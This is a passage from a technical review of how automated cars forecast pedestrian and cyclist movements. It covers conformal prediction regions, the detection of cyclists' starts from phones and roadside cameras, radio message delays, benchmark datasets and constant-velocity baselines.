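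The safety result is weaker evidence. The cyclists followed their recorded tracks whatever the car did, so none swerved because it came close. The car also had several margins on top of the forecast: the 1.5 metres, the surplus area of the rectangles and a new plan four times a second. These can hide many errors in the forecast regions. The team extended the forecasts to as much as 7 seconds, but the reliability tests on these methods stopped at 2.5 seconds. Overtaking needs the longer forecasts, since a car at 50 km/h takes about three seconds just to get from 20 metres behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h to 10 metres ahead.

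### Regions with a guarantee

Instead of checking afterwards whether regions are reliable, engineers can set their size from recorded errors. This approach, conformal prediction, works with any forecasting model. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a study of a robot that balances on a ball and avoids moving obstacles, sets out the recipe:

1. Run the forecaster on n recorded tracks that it hasn't been trained on, and note how far each forecast missed at a given time ahead.
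2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a region with probability 1 − α, take the error in place (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and use it as the radius of a circle around every new forecast.

With 99 tracks and a 95% region, the radius of every circle is the 95th smallest error, for example 1.1 metres. If the new person comes from the same population as the 99, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% probability that it is among the lowest 95 and the person is inside the circle. This guarantee holds even if the forecaster is poor, but the circles will then be large.

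The guarantee applies to one moment at a time. To cover a whole path of 25 moments at 95%, the simplest method allows each moment a 0.2% chance of failure, which requires at least 499 recorded tracks and much larger circles. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2026) warn in *eCP* that over long horizons the regions can become too large to be useful to a planner. They propose using symmetry to shrink the regions, for example by averaging the forecasts for rotated copies of a scene, and outline an experiment with pedestrians to test the method.

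A fixed circle is also the wrong shape for somebody who may stay or go. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) argues that correcting the size afterwards doesn't make the regions any better, and instead trains the pedestrian forecaster to be reliable from the start. Another approach is to guarantee the combined coverage of several small regions. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on a common benchmark of walking pedestrians. The separate regions and a single box both contained about 90% of the true paths, as intended. In scenes with a lot of movement, the separate regions were typically two to three times narrower in each coordinate than the box. Coverage still averaged 90.9% when the test scene was left out of calibration. However, the benchmark scenes show people walking among others, and few include a kerb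 with a car approaching.

### What an average can hide

The guarantee is an average over everybody, called marginal coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the regions may be too large for some kinds of case and too small for others, and that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that, on a standard set of recorded drives, standard conformal regions contained 90% of vehicles' true positions on average, as intended, but only 66.9% for vehicles that were turning. A method that allows for the different make-up of the turning group raised its coverage to about 90%. The standard method's average coverage also varied with the calibration data. Over 1,000 random choices of that data,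 it reached at least 90% in only 55% of cases, so a carmaker that calibrates once can't know whether its own coverage reaches 90%.

The problem is worse for starts, because they are rare. Suppose a woman waits at the kerb for 30 seconds and then steps off, and the program continually forecasts her position one second ahead. Only the forecasts made in the last second of her wait, about 3% of the total, are for a time after she steps off. If every forecast region covers only the spot where she stands, about 97% of them will be correct, so the program passes a 95% test without ever forecasting the step.

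Regions that adapt during use don't solve this. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots moving through crowds, compares each earlier forecast with where people went and resizes the next regions accordingly. This limits the regions' long-run failure rate, but the first evidence of a start arrives after the woman has left the kerb, when the region has already failed.

Calibrating each movement separately only partly helps. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes methods that guarantee coverage for each of several groups, and a car could use the recogniser's output to form the groups. But a woman who will step off the kerb in half a second may look like everyone else who is waiting, so the recogniser puts her in the waiting group. The guarantee is needed for people who are about to change their motion, and nobody can identify all of them in advance.

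A planner can at least avoid the 95% cut-off by adding up the probability that lies in the car's path. In the example, a reliable forecast without further cues would put this total at about 3% throughout the wait, so with the 2% threshold from the earlier braking calculation, the car would brake for every person standing at a kerb. The probability is useful only if it rises shortly before the step and stays lower the rest of the time, which requires additional information such as posture or gaze.

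Tests could measure this by reporting coverage separately for forecasts made in the last second or two before a transition. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of evaluation a key missing piece and provides software for it. In the Aschaffenburg results, Zernetsch and colleagues found the mixture reliable for starting cyclists, with an error of 0.03, but they pooled forecasts made just before the start with those from the rest of the wait.

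## Can roadside cameras and phones give an earlier warning?

A car can't detect that a pedestrian has started moving if the pedestrian is hidden from its sensors. In the earlier example of a child running out from behind an obstruction, a car at 50 km/h would have hit the child even with no detection delay. A camera on a lamp post might have had a clear view behind the parked van, and a phone in the child's pocket would have recorded the first step regardless of where the van was. If either sends its data to the car by radio, the car can brake before the child appears.

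Roadside cameras have blind spots too. At the Aschaffenburg intersection, a standard image detector found the bicycle in 90% of the pictures taken from the side, but in only 25% of those taken by a camera the cyclists were riding towards. It also missed more riders at dusk and in a thunderstorm. The system needs views from both of its cameras to calculate a cyclist's position in space, so it can no longer do this when a truck blocks one of them.

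In these tests, researchers from Kassel, Passau and Aschaffenburg filled such gaps with a phone in the cyclist's trouser pocket, which supplied speed, turning rate and a rough satellite position. The phone data improved tracking in more than 84% of the turning scenes where something blocked the view. When both cameras could see the cyclist, they located him to within 10 centimetres and the phone data added nothing.

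### How a phone recognises a start

The recogniser in *Starting Movement Detection of Cyclists Using Smart Devices* uses a phone's accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, and its gyroscope, which measures rotation. It reads both 50 times a second.

1. The program removes gravity from the acceleration and rotates the readings so that one axis points straight up. It doesn't know which way the phone faces in the pocket, so it keeps only the total strength of the horizontal part. Components of 3 and 4 m/s² always give √(3² + 4²) = 5 m/s².
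2. It cuts the signals into windows covering, for example, the last 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. A short window responds quickly, and a long one shows whether a movement lasts.
3. It summarises each window in a few numbers, called features. These include the minimum, the maximum, the slope, the energy (based on the squared readings) and the strength of slow repeating movements such as pedalling. There are 164 features in all.
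4. During development, an automatic selection discards features that don't help. For a phone in the trouser pocket, only the energy of rotation about horizontal axes remained. This makes sense, because the thigh swings about a horizontal axis when a rider pushes off or pedals.
5. Boosted decision trees classify the movement. A decision tree sorts a case by a series of thresholds, such as whether the energy exceeds a certain value. Boosting adds trees one at a time and trains each to correct the errors that the previous ones left. The trouser-pocket version has 300 trees, each at most three thresholds deep.
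6. The scores of boosted trees tend to give overconfident probabilities, so the program passes each score s through a fitted curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)). With a = 1 and b = 0, a score of 3 means 95%. If the fit gives a = 0.6, the same score means 86%.
7. The program averages the latest probabilities and reports a start when the probability of "moving" passes a threshold.

The trees also learn the starting phase, before the wheel turns, as a separate class. They can then assign an ambiguous movement, such as a shift of weight, to this class instead of "moving", which prevents some false alarms.

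In the test, 49 cyclists made 84 starts at the Aschaffenburg intersection. Each had one phone in a trouser pocket, one in a backpack, one at the chest and one on the bicycle. A single model for all four places detected starts with an F1 score of 67%, on average 0.33 seconds after the wheel began to turn. A separate model for the trouser pocket reached 94% at 0.34 seconds. If the recogniser missed no starts, an F1 score of 94% means a false alarm in about one scene in nine, and 67% means one in two.

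Many false alarms came at the beginning of the wait, when riders got off the saddle or adjusted a pedal. When the team counted only the last seven seconds before each start, the score for phones in the trouser pocket rose to 97.6% at 0.35 seconds. The recogniser detected some starts more than a second before the wheel turned. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tried 250 settings for each model and picked the best based on results from the same 84 starts.

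The phone needs 0.44 seconds in total, including 0.1 seconds that the team allows for the radio link. The camera in a moving car needed almost 0.7 seconds to reach a similar F1 score, although with different cyclists. The phone might therefore give an earlier warning even when the car has a clear view.

### Turns, watches and instrumented bicycles

In later tests the group extended the phone recogniser to waiting, starting, moving and stopping. Its macro F1 score was 72%, with an average detection time of 0.36 seconds. A macro score is the average of the scores for each class, so rare stops count as much as long waits. For left turns, right turns and riding straight on, the score was 82%, with an average detection time of 0.38 seconds. Turns may be easier to recognise because a gyroscope measures the change of direction directly.

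Using more devices helps a little. *Extended Coopetitive Soft Gating Ensemble* (Deist, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) combined a phone in the pocket, a watch on the wrist and a second watch strapped to the helmet. Their separate F1 scores were 77%, 79% and 72%, and together they reached 81%. The helmet watch probably did worst because riders turn their heads to look at the traffic. The combined system often mistook steady riding for stopping, but the overall score only partly reflects this because 69% of the data were labelled as waiting.

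The method gives each device a weight proportional to 1/eⁿ, where e is its expected error and n is adjustable. If two devices have expected errors of 0.2 and 0.4 and n is 2, their weights are 80% and 20%. With n = 0 all devices get equal weight, and with a large n the device with the lowest expected error gets almost all of it.

Phone data can also reveal a turn well before it begins. *Explainable LSTM-Based Cyclist Intention Prediction at Intersections* (Oczko, Başaran and Dressler) used 680 rides through one Berlin junction that cyclists had recorded with an app. A recurrent network predicted each cyclist's direction from satellite positions and the phone's orientation. On average, it gave the correct direction a probability of at least 90% from 45 metres before the centre of the junction for right turns and riding straight on, and from 28 metres for left turns. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers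 28 metres in about five seconds.

That 90% is the average probability the network assigned to the right answer, not the share of predictions it got right. The test included only 17 left turns. The team filled the gaps between satellite fixes by drawing a line from each fix to the next, so part of the input depended on positions the cyclist had not yet reached, which a phone in live use would not have.

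Sensors built into the bicycle would remove the need to know where the rider keeps the phone. Mathuseck and colleagues, cited by Oczko and colleagues, fitted several motion sensors to a bicycle and recognised pedalling, coasting and braking. But a sensor on the frame may miss the push of the leg before the bicycle rolls. In the 84 starts, the phone on the bicycle gave poorer results than the one in the trouser pocket.

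### Combining the car, the junction and the phone

There are two main ways to combine sources. In feature-level fusion, the sources send measurements, or summaries of them, to a single classifier. In decision-level fusion, each source runs its own classifier and sends only the resulting probabilities. Feature-level fusion keeps more information, but decision-level fusion needs less data and handles the loss of a source more easily. When the group combined the phone, watch and helmet, decision-level fusion recognised changes after 0.19 to 0.38 seconds. A mixture of both levels took 0.24 to 0.72 seconds but scored higher.

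The simplest decision-level method multiplies odds:

combined odds = odds from source A × odds from source B / prior odds

Suppose 10% of waiting cyclists are about to start, so the prior odds are 1/9. For one rider, the estimated probability is 20% from a camera (odds of 1/4) and 60% from her phone (odds of 3/2). The combined odds are (1/4 × 3/2) ÷ (1/9) ≈ 3.4, or a probability of 77%. This assumes that the two sources make independent errors. If the rider sways from one leg to the other, both estimates may be too high for the same reason, and so the combined result would be too high as well.

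Bieshaar and colleagues combined the phone with the roadside video recogniser at both levels. The devices transmit only the strength of the phone's acceleration, the position of the head and the output of each recogniser. The table compares results for the same 84 starts, with times measured from the first turn of the wheel.

| Input | F1 score | Start recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, one model for all places | 67% | 0.33 s |
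| Phone, model for the trouser pocket | 94% | 0.34 s |
| Phone, as used in the fusion study | 80% | 0.16 s |
| Roadside camera | 98% | 0.14 s |
| Camera and phone | 98% | 0.13 s |
| Camera and phone, higher threshold | 99% | 0.24 s |

When the cyclist was in full view, adding the phone improved the camera's result by a hundredth of a second, or by one or two scenes. The phone helped more where the camera alone had trouble. It removed the false alarm from the pedestrian who passed close to the bicycle and steadied the output during the storm. If the cameras can't see the cyclist, the system relies on the phone alone, and an F1 score of 80% in that case implies a false alarm in about a third of the scenes.

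The group also combined all three sources, and nearly all the fusion methods did better than the car alone. The best raised the F1 score for waiting, starting, moving and stopping by up to 30%, and fusion shortened the average detection time by up to 30%. If the car alone needs 0.67 seconds, a 30% reduction saves 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

Position forecasts improved most when the sources shared complete forecasts. The combined forecast had the lowest median error and was significantly better than the car's own, but not significantly better than that of the roadside cameras alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the cameras' better view. Sharing only the recognised movements did not significantly improve the forecasts, because the car still calculated the path from its own data.

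### When the message arrives late

Messages take time to reach the car, and some arrive late or out of order. The group tested the effect of delay by holding back the roadside forecasts before combining them with the car's. The car has to shift and rotate an old forecast to account for how the cyclist has moved since it was made. The benefit of combining the forecasts shrank as the delay grew and disappeared at about one second.

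This is an average over all kinds of motion. Most of the recordings show cyclists waiting or riding steadily, and for them a one-second-old forecast is still good. But if a cyclist set off half a second ago, a forecast made a second ago predicts that he is still waiting.

The detection times give a better idea of how much delay a system can tolerate. The roadside camera recognised a start after 0.14 seconds, and the car's own camera after about 0.67 seconds. If a message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, it reaches the car about 0.43 seconds before the car's own camera recognises the start. A car at 50 km/h travels 6 metres in that time. If the message takes half a second, the lead almost disappears. If it takes a full second, it arrives nearly half a second after the car's own camera has recognised the start.

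The comparison is different for a hidden person, because the car can't recognise the start at all. But in the earlier example, where a pedestrian steps out one metre from the path of a car at 50 km/h, only 0.29 seconds are left for sensing, recognition and decision. A message that is already one second old arrives far too late for the car to stop.

Many studies leave out communication delay. Bieshaar and colleagues assumed no considerable delay when they combined camera and phone data. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) simulates a car that receives warnings about people outside its sensors' view. The car slows gently if they are far away and brakes hard if they are close. The simulated radio link has no delay and never fails.

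### What the standard message contains

Europe already has a standard radio message for this purpose, the vulnerable road user (VRU) awareness message. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, defines it in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vulnerable Road Users (VRU) awareness; Part 3* (2023). ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Testing; Conformance test specifications for Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) sets out tests of whether devices follow the standard.

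A vulnerable road user awareness message contains the person's position, speed and direction, and can also include a predicted path. *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (Ostendorf, Garlichs and Wolf, 2025) lists the rules for sending it. A device waits at least 0.1 seconds and at most 5 seconds between messages. Within these limits, it sends a new one when the person has moved 4 metres, turned by 4 degrees or changed speed by 0.5 m/s since the last message, or when the probability that their path will cross a vehicle's has changed by 10%.

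The woman in the earlier examples, who sets off at 2 m/s², reaches 0.5 m/s after 0.25 seconds. The device checks the rules every 0.1 seconds, so it would send the message 0.25 to 0.35 seconds after she began to move, about as soon as the phone recogniser reports a cyclist's start. But satellite receivers in ordinary phones update only about once a second, so the phone's motion sensors would have to track her speed between updates. ETSI's document covers indications of a change in motion only in an annex of ideas for further study.

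If everybody carries a sender, the radio channel may become crowded. The standard therefore lets a device skip its message if another device nearby has already reported nearly the same position, speed and direction. Ostendorf and colleagues simulated this with cyclists in Hannover's morning traffic. Skipping messages lowered the median share of cyclists within 50 metres that cars were aware of from 80% to 66.6%. This was partly because the standard allows comparisons with old messages, so a device may skip its message because of where another rider was five seconds ago. Checking for duplicates when a message arrives raised the figure to 71.4%.

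Skipping messages hardly freed enough of the channel to justify this loss. Even when none were skipped, the cyclists' messages typically kept the channel busy only 2.8% of the time, and 19.2% at worst. The standard skipping rule lowered the worst case to 18%, and the improved rule lowered it to 13.9%.

Another way to save capacity is for one device to send messages on behalf of a group. Valle, Bleckert and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Negotiated Implicit ETSI VAM Clustering*, simulated groups that form without extra messages, which reduced channel load by about 20% compared with the standard's grouping method. They count a person as known if a message has arrived within the last three seconds. That is enough to show that people are standing at a crossing, but a pedestrian can step out and be hit in less time. A group also hides the person who matters here, the one who sets off while the others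 wait, until her device detects the difference and sends its own message again.

Experiments have also tested warnings to the pedestrian. *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians* (2025) compares warnings on the participant's phone with a sound from an approaching vehicle on a fixed track. It lists several problems with relying on phones, including battery use, crowded channels and needless alerts to people who aren't crossing.

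### Where the person is, and who takes part

When somebody is hidden, the car most needs to know their position, but position is what the phone measures worst. The estimated error in the Berlin rides averaged 7 metres, about twice the width of a traffic lane, so a person at the kerb could appear to be in the opposite lane or inside a building. The start recogniser also discards the direction of movement, so it detects that a cyclist is setting off but not whether he is heading for the road.

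The group avoided the position problem by having the phone forecast a path relative to the cyclist, which the car then adds to the position it has measured. These forecasts were less accurate than camera-based ones for most movements, but better for starts. The method still requires the car or a roadside camera to see the cyclist. If a roadside camera loses him behind a truck, the phone can continue the track from his last known position. With a speed error of 0.3 m/s, the position would be off by 60 centimetres after two seconds, which is far better than a satellite fix. If no camera has ever seen him, the car has only the satellite position. It could reasonably slow down, but with false alarms in at least one scene in nine, it should not brake hard.

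A phone link also requires both the car and the cyclist to be equipped. If 30% of cars and 30% of cyclists took part, only 9% of their encounters would have a working link. A roadside camera needs only the car to be equipped, so it would cover 30% of encounters at its junction. It also protects children and others without a phone. The group considers it unfeasible to put cameras on every road and suggests placing them at busy junctions, where many accidents happen and views are often blocked.

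People may not want to take part, since a device that broadcasts its position several times a second can reveal where its owner goes. ETSI's standard has a section on privacy. Running the recogniser on the phone avoids sending out raw sensor data, but the phone still has to send the car its position. Sending messages only when a vehicle is close would reveal less and save battery, but the phone would have to detect the vehicle in time.

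## Do the results hold on other streets and in dangerous situations?

Researchers measured most of the recognition times by running a program on recordings, many of them from the same Aschaffenburg junction as its training data. The pedestrians and cyclists in the Daimler recordings were following instructions, and the people Quintero and colleagues studied mostly walked in a laboratory. These tests don't show how well the programs would work on other streets. They also provide little evidence about dangerous situations, because hardly anyone in the recordings came close to being hit.

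Even the ordinary starts may be unrepresentative. Most of the pedestrians standing at the Aschaffenburg junction were waiting for a green light, so many presumably set off after the cars had stopped. Someone who runs for a bus may lean further forward, which a camera could recognise sooner, or may break into a run from a walk without standing still. The recordings can't show which is more common.

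### When the detector misses the person

A system can't predict the motion of someone it hasn't detected. The image detector found bicycles in 90% of the pictures taken from the side but in only 25% of those taken from the front. It did worse from the front in 50 of 51 recordings, so a few unusual scenes can't explain the gap. It found the riders about equally often, in 82.5% of the pictures from the side and 78% from the front. From the front, the rider's body hides much of the bicycle. A car that meets an oncoming cyclist has a similar view, and a car that follows one probably does too. The Aschaffenburg group counted someone as a cyclist only if the detector found a person and a bicycle that overlapped in the picture. By that rule, most of the riders detected from the front would be mistaken for pedestrians.

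Eleven of the recordings were made in the evening or during a thunderstorm. In these, the share of people the detector found was 11 percentage points lower with one camera and 21 points lower with the other. The sample is small and the detector is several years old, but Zhang and colleagues still list crowds, people hidden from view and poor light as problems for newer detectors. They also report a shortage of labelled pictures of people on e-scooters or with walking aids.

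Missed detections are especially harmful around a start or a turn, because a tracker fills the gaps by assuming that the person keeps moving as before. A detector that misses one picture in five at random finds the person in all of ten successive pictures only 11% of the time. Real gaps tend to be longer than random misses would produce, because a parked van or a dark patch of road affects many pictures in a row.

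### What the public datasets label

To test a recogniser on other streets, researchers need recordings with marked starts and stops. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues) and *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) compare several datasets filmed from cars. Two other datasets, ETH/UCY and inD, show people from above. ETH/UCY is the common benchmark of walking pedestrians, and inD was filmed with drones.

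| Dataset | Recordings | Labels | Starts and stops marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | 346 short clips from cars | 2,800 pedestrians, with behaviour for 686 | Only as a change of label |
| PIE | 6 hours from a car, Toronto, by day | 1,800 pedestrians: standing or walking, looking, crossing, rated intention | Only as a change of label |
| TITAN | Clips from cars, Tokyo | 8,600 pedestrians, 33 kinds of behaviour | Only as a change of label |
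| STIP | Drives with three cameras | 3,300 pedestrians, crossing intention | No |
| PSI | Clips from cars | 180 pedestrians, intention as it changes over time | No |
| IDD-PeD | City in South Asia, day and night | 5,000 pedestrians, 19 kinds of behaviour, whether person and car influenced each other | Only as a change of label |
| ETH/UCY | Five scenes, no focus on cars | Positions every 0.4 seconds | No |
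| inD | Four junctions in Aachen | Position, speed and direction of 13,599 road users, 25 times a second | No |
| Aschaffenburg | One junction | Tracks with states of motion | Yes |

Guo and colleagues identified starts and stops in JAAD, PIE and TITAN from changes of label. This works for predicting a change within the next two seconds. It works less well for measuring detection times, because one annotator may switch from "standing" to "walking" when the heel lifts and another when the foot lands. A step takes about 0.4 seconds in Quintero and colleagues' recordings, so the choice of moment could affect the measured detection time by more than the difference between two recognisers. In ETH/UCY, a whole start can fall between two successive positions.

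The datasets filmed from cars also contain few surprises. In PIE, whose intention labels come from viewers' answers, 512 people seemed to want to cross and then did so in front of the car, while only two crossed when viewers had thought they didn't want to. Rasouli and colleagues call this reassuring evidence of how well people read each other. But it also means that tests on PIE include almost no pedestrians who step out without first looking as if they will cross. Bokkasam and colleagues add that the car is standing still in many PIE frames, so many of the crossings involve little danger.

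JAAD is also unbalanced because most of its pedestrians are labeled as crossing or about to cross, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025).

### Why a straight line is hard to beat

The constant-velocity rule extrapolates a person's path using the speed and direction between their last two positions. It can't predict a start, a stop or a turn, but it scores well on average because most people in most recordings do none of these.

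Suppose a test contains 100 forecasts, three of them made just before somebody starts or stops. The straight-line rule misses by 15 centimetres on the 97 steady cases and by 1.2 metres on the other three, for an average error of 18.2 centimetres. A learned model halves the error on the three changes to 60 centimetres but is 2 centimetres worse on the steady cases. Its average error is 18.3 centimetres, so it ranks below the straight-line rule although it is far more useful to a car.

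Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested the constant-velocity rule on ETH/UCY in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. The networks received 3.2 seconds of each track and forecast the next 4.8, and each was tested on a scene left out of its training. The rule had a lower average error than every network that gave a single forecast. On the scene filmed outside a hotel, the rule missed by 27 centimetres and a recurrent network by 2.91 metres. People there mostly walk up and down the picture, while in the other scenes they mostly walk across it, and the network had learned the usual direction from those other scenes. The Aschaffenburg network avoids this problem because it receives speeds in the person's own frame of reference.

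*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) repeated the comparison with five newer networks. The networks clearly beat the rule when each could make 20 forecasts and only the best one counted, but none beat it when each made only one. The most accurate network needed 131 milliseconds per scene, compared with 0.15 for the rule.

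In the third test, *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) replayed over four hours of a real car's laser-scanner recordings from the centre of Tartu, Estonia, through a complete driving program. The program had to detect and track the pedestrians itself and have the forecasts ready within 0.4 seconds on a laptop.

| Study | Constant velocity | Best network, one forecast | Best network, several forecasts |
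|---|---|---|---|
| Schöller and colleagues | 0.39 m | 0.44 m | 0.32 m (best of 20) |
| Uhlemann and colleagues | 0.52 m | 0.56 m | 0.23 m (best of 20) |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | 1.61 m | 1.75 m | 0.92 m (best of 10) |

The figures are average errors over the next 4.8 seconds. A car can't use the last column directly because the best forecast is only known afterwards. When Schöller and colleagues had the rule make 20 forecasts by varying its direction at random, and kept the best one, its error fell to 0.28 metres, lower than that of the networks they compared it with.

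The first two rows show the same rule on the same five scenes, but its error differs by 13 centimetres, more than the gap between the rule and the best single-forecast network in either study. One likely reason is that Schöller and colleagues included tracks with as little as 0.8 seconds left to predict, over which errors stay small. A new model can therefore look better or worse than an old one just because its developers prepared the data differently.

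The errors in Tartu were about three times as large as on the benchmark. Zabolotnii and colleagues had to use networks trained elsewhere, because detection errors made their own recordings unsuitable for training. This puts the networks at a disadvantage, but a carmaker entering a new city would face the same problem. The network that used a map did worst, with an error of 2.59 metres. Some pedestrians came into view so close to the car that only a short track existed. When the team gave the best network only two past positions instead of eight, its error on the best of five forecasts rose from 1.13 to 1.28 metres.

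In *TrajEvo* (2025), a language model writes prediction rules, tests them and improves them step by step. The resulting rules beat constant velocity and several older networks on ETH/UCY, but they don't beat the best recent networks. Assuming constant acceleration is much less accurate than assuming constant velocity. The first version of *TrajEvo* reports average errors of 1.44 metres for constant acceleration and 0.52 metres for constant velocity, using the best-of-20 score. A person who is speeding up soon reaches walking pace, but the constant-acceleration formula predicts that they will be sprinting a few seconds later.

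Learned models may still help with sudden changes. At Aschaffenburg, the learned network's error was over a third lower than a constant-velocity filter's on pedestrian starts and stops, but 11% higher on steady cycling. In an example Uhlemann and colleagues selected, a pedestrian changed from one state of motion to another and every method failed, including the rule. They also found that the networks often predicted movement in various directions for people who were standing still, which could make a car brake for someone waiting at a bus stop. They suggest an approach close to the two-stage forecast, in which a network learns to detect standing and changes of state, and a straight line predicts steady motion.

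### Taking a crossing predictor to another city

To test programs that predict whether someone will cross, researchers can train them on one dataset and evaluate them on another. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested eleven programs using PIE and two versions of JAAD. All of them did much worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than a random guess based on how often people cross. Their ranking also changed. General video networks did about as well as programs designed for pedestrians, so a small lead on one dataset is weak evidence that a program will do better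 on another street.

One reason may be that the pedestrians differ between datasets. In the smaller version of JAAD, 62% of them cross, compared with 19% in the full version and 28% in PIE. Gesnouin and colleagues corrected for this difference during training, but others remained, such as how large the pedestrians appear in the picture.

The move affected the stated probabilities as well as the ranking. Gesnouin and colleagues averaged the outputs of three versions of each program, each trained on a different dataset, and tested the average on the full version of JAAD. Two of the programs had nearly equal AUCs of 0.76 and 0.74, but their stated probabilities were off by an average of 20 and 9 percentage points. Either error would be serious for a car that brakes when the probability exceeds 2%, and the AUC doesn't measure such errors.

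The problem persisted in November 2026, when Vinkestijn and You trained several programs on PIE and tested them on JAAD. One of them, retrained to predict crossings two to four seconds ahead, had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.48, worse than guessing. Its accuracy four seconds ahead was still 70%, because it predicted "not crossing" for almost everybody and in 66% of the cases the person didn't cross. JAAD contains no record of the car's speed, so Vinkestijn and You estimated it from the video. The estimates probably didn't cause the poor results, since another program did equally well on PIE with estimated and recorded speeds.

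Training on more than one dataset is an obvious remedy. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) compares programs trained on both PIE and JAAD, but tests them only on data from the same two sources, so it doesn't show how well they would work elsewhere.

The type of street also matters. Bokkasam and colleagues filmed dense traffic in a South Asian city, often on roads without signals or marked crossings. Drivers there rarely yield, and pedestrians keep changing speed and direction as they cross. The best of eight crossing predictors had an AUC of 0.86 on PIE and 0.71 on these streets, and another fell from 0.86 to 0.61. The team set aside 70% of the new recordings for training, so the programs had presumably learned from this traffic, and the drop seems to be due more to harder streets than to an unfamiliar dataset.

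They split the results by conditions:

- At night, the best program's AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.74 by day. Another program fell to 0.51, which is practically guessing.
- When something partly hid the pedestrian, the best program lost only 0.01.
- When the pedestrian and the car influenced each other's movements, it lost 0.04.

The last condition mattered much more for path forecasts. The most accurate forecaster's squared error 1.5 seconds ahead was 227 without such an interaction and 581 with one, which means its typical distance error was about 60% larger. Bokkasam and colleagues explain that interactions often involve abrupt movements by the pedestrian. Good forecasts matter most in these encounters, but the overall average also includes many people who have nothing to do with the car.

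### Counting the errors that matter

*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* gives more weight to large errors in both training and scoring. It uses data from one of the inD junctions, observing each person for 1.6 seconds and forecasting up to 2.4 seconds ahead. An ordinary recurrent network missed the final position by more than a metre in 12.7% of the test cases. When errors above a metre counted 20% more during training, the share fell to 10.2%. Adding the time to collision with up to nine vehicles, and whether the person was in one of four crossing areas, lowered it to 9.6%.

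The extra inputs helped only after separate small networks had condensed them. Feeding them directly into the recurrent network raised its average error from 0.21 to 1.56 metres. The coding of the inputs may have contributed to the larger error. An empty vehicle slot had a time to collision of zero, the same as a car about to hit the person, and a car not on a collision course had a very large one.

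TTC as an input also gives no warning that a woman standing at the kerb is about to move, because she isn't on a collision course with anybody until she does. The study doesn't show how large the errors are for the people in most danger, because it doesn't split them by TTC. According to the paper, researchers commonly treat a TTC below about 1.5 seconds as a severe conflict, 1.5 to 3 seconds as critical and above 3 seconds as less critical, so a test could easily report the forecast error for each band. The comparison should also include a constant-velocity rule, which this study lacks.

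The size of a position error doesn't always show how much it matters for the car's driving. Suppose one forecast puts a man half a metre too far along the pavement, and another leaves a woman at the kerb when she is already half a metre into the road. Both errors add the same amount to the average error. The first doesn't change what the car should do, but if the second delays braking from a TTC of 1.07 seconds to 0.82, a car at 50 km/h hits the woman at 27 km/h instead of stopping just in time. Researchers could measure the effect of a forecast error by running the car's planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the path the person actually took, and comparing the two plans.

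Zabolotnii and colleagues took a smaller step in this direction. They recalculated the error each time a person's track gained a new position, then averaged it for each person before averaging across people. Someone in view briefly therefore counted as much as someone in view for a minute. They cite earlier work in which this measure matched driving performance better than the usual average error when the forecaster ran inside a driving program. In their own test, the car followed its recorded route regardless of the forecast, so neither the car nor the pedestrians could react to a mistake.

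### Simulated pedestrians

In a simulator, the car and the pedestrian can react to each other, and a near-collision can be repeated as often as necessary without endangering anyone. The simulator's usefulness depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* warns that pedestrians with a fixed script may make a car look safer than it is, because they never hesitate, step out tentatively or turn back.

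The simulated pedestrian in that study learned to cross by trial and error in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, based on imprecise estimates of the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles, and it moves about 0.35 seconds later. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a car hits it, with smaller deductions for waiting and for near misses. From these rules it learned several habits seen in real pedestrians, such as accepting shorter gaps after a long wait and turning back more often in dense traffic.

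The model's pedestrian crossed safely in 82.3% of 10,000 attempts, did not cross in 10.2% and was in a collision in 7.5%. CARLA's standard pedestrian had collisions in 23.3% of attempts. Both collision rates are far higher than on real roads, partly because the simulated drivers never give way to pedestrians. A developer could use the model to find situations that a car handles badly, but not to estimate how often the car would hit somebody in a real city. The study didn't use the model to test an automated car.

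The model is also better suited to testing a planner than a start recogniser. Its pedestrian moves at one of four set speeds and only along the line of a marked crossing. It doesn't lean, shift its weight or glance over its shoulder, so a simulation built on the model would leave out the early signs that the video and posture methods rely on.

### What a fair test of early detection would report

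The basic result should be the lead time at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. The Aschaffenburg network, for example, raises at least two false alarms per minute of standing, or at least 120 per hour. Two recognisers are comparable only if designers set both to the same hourly rate, and designers should choose the threshold on recordings not used for the test.

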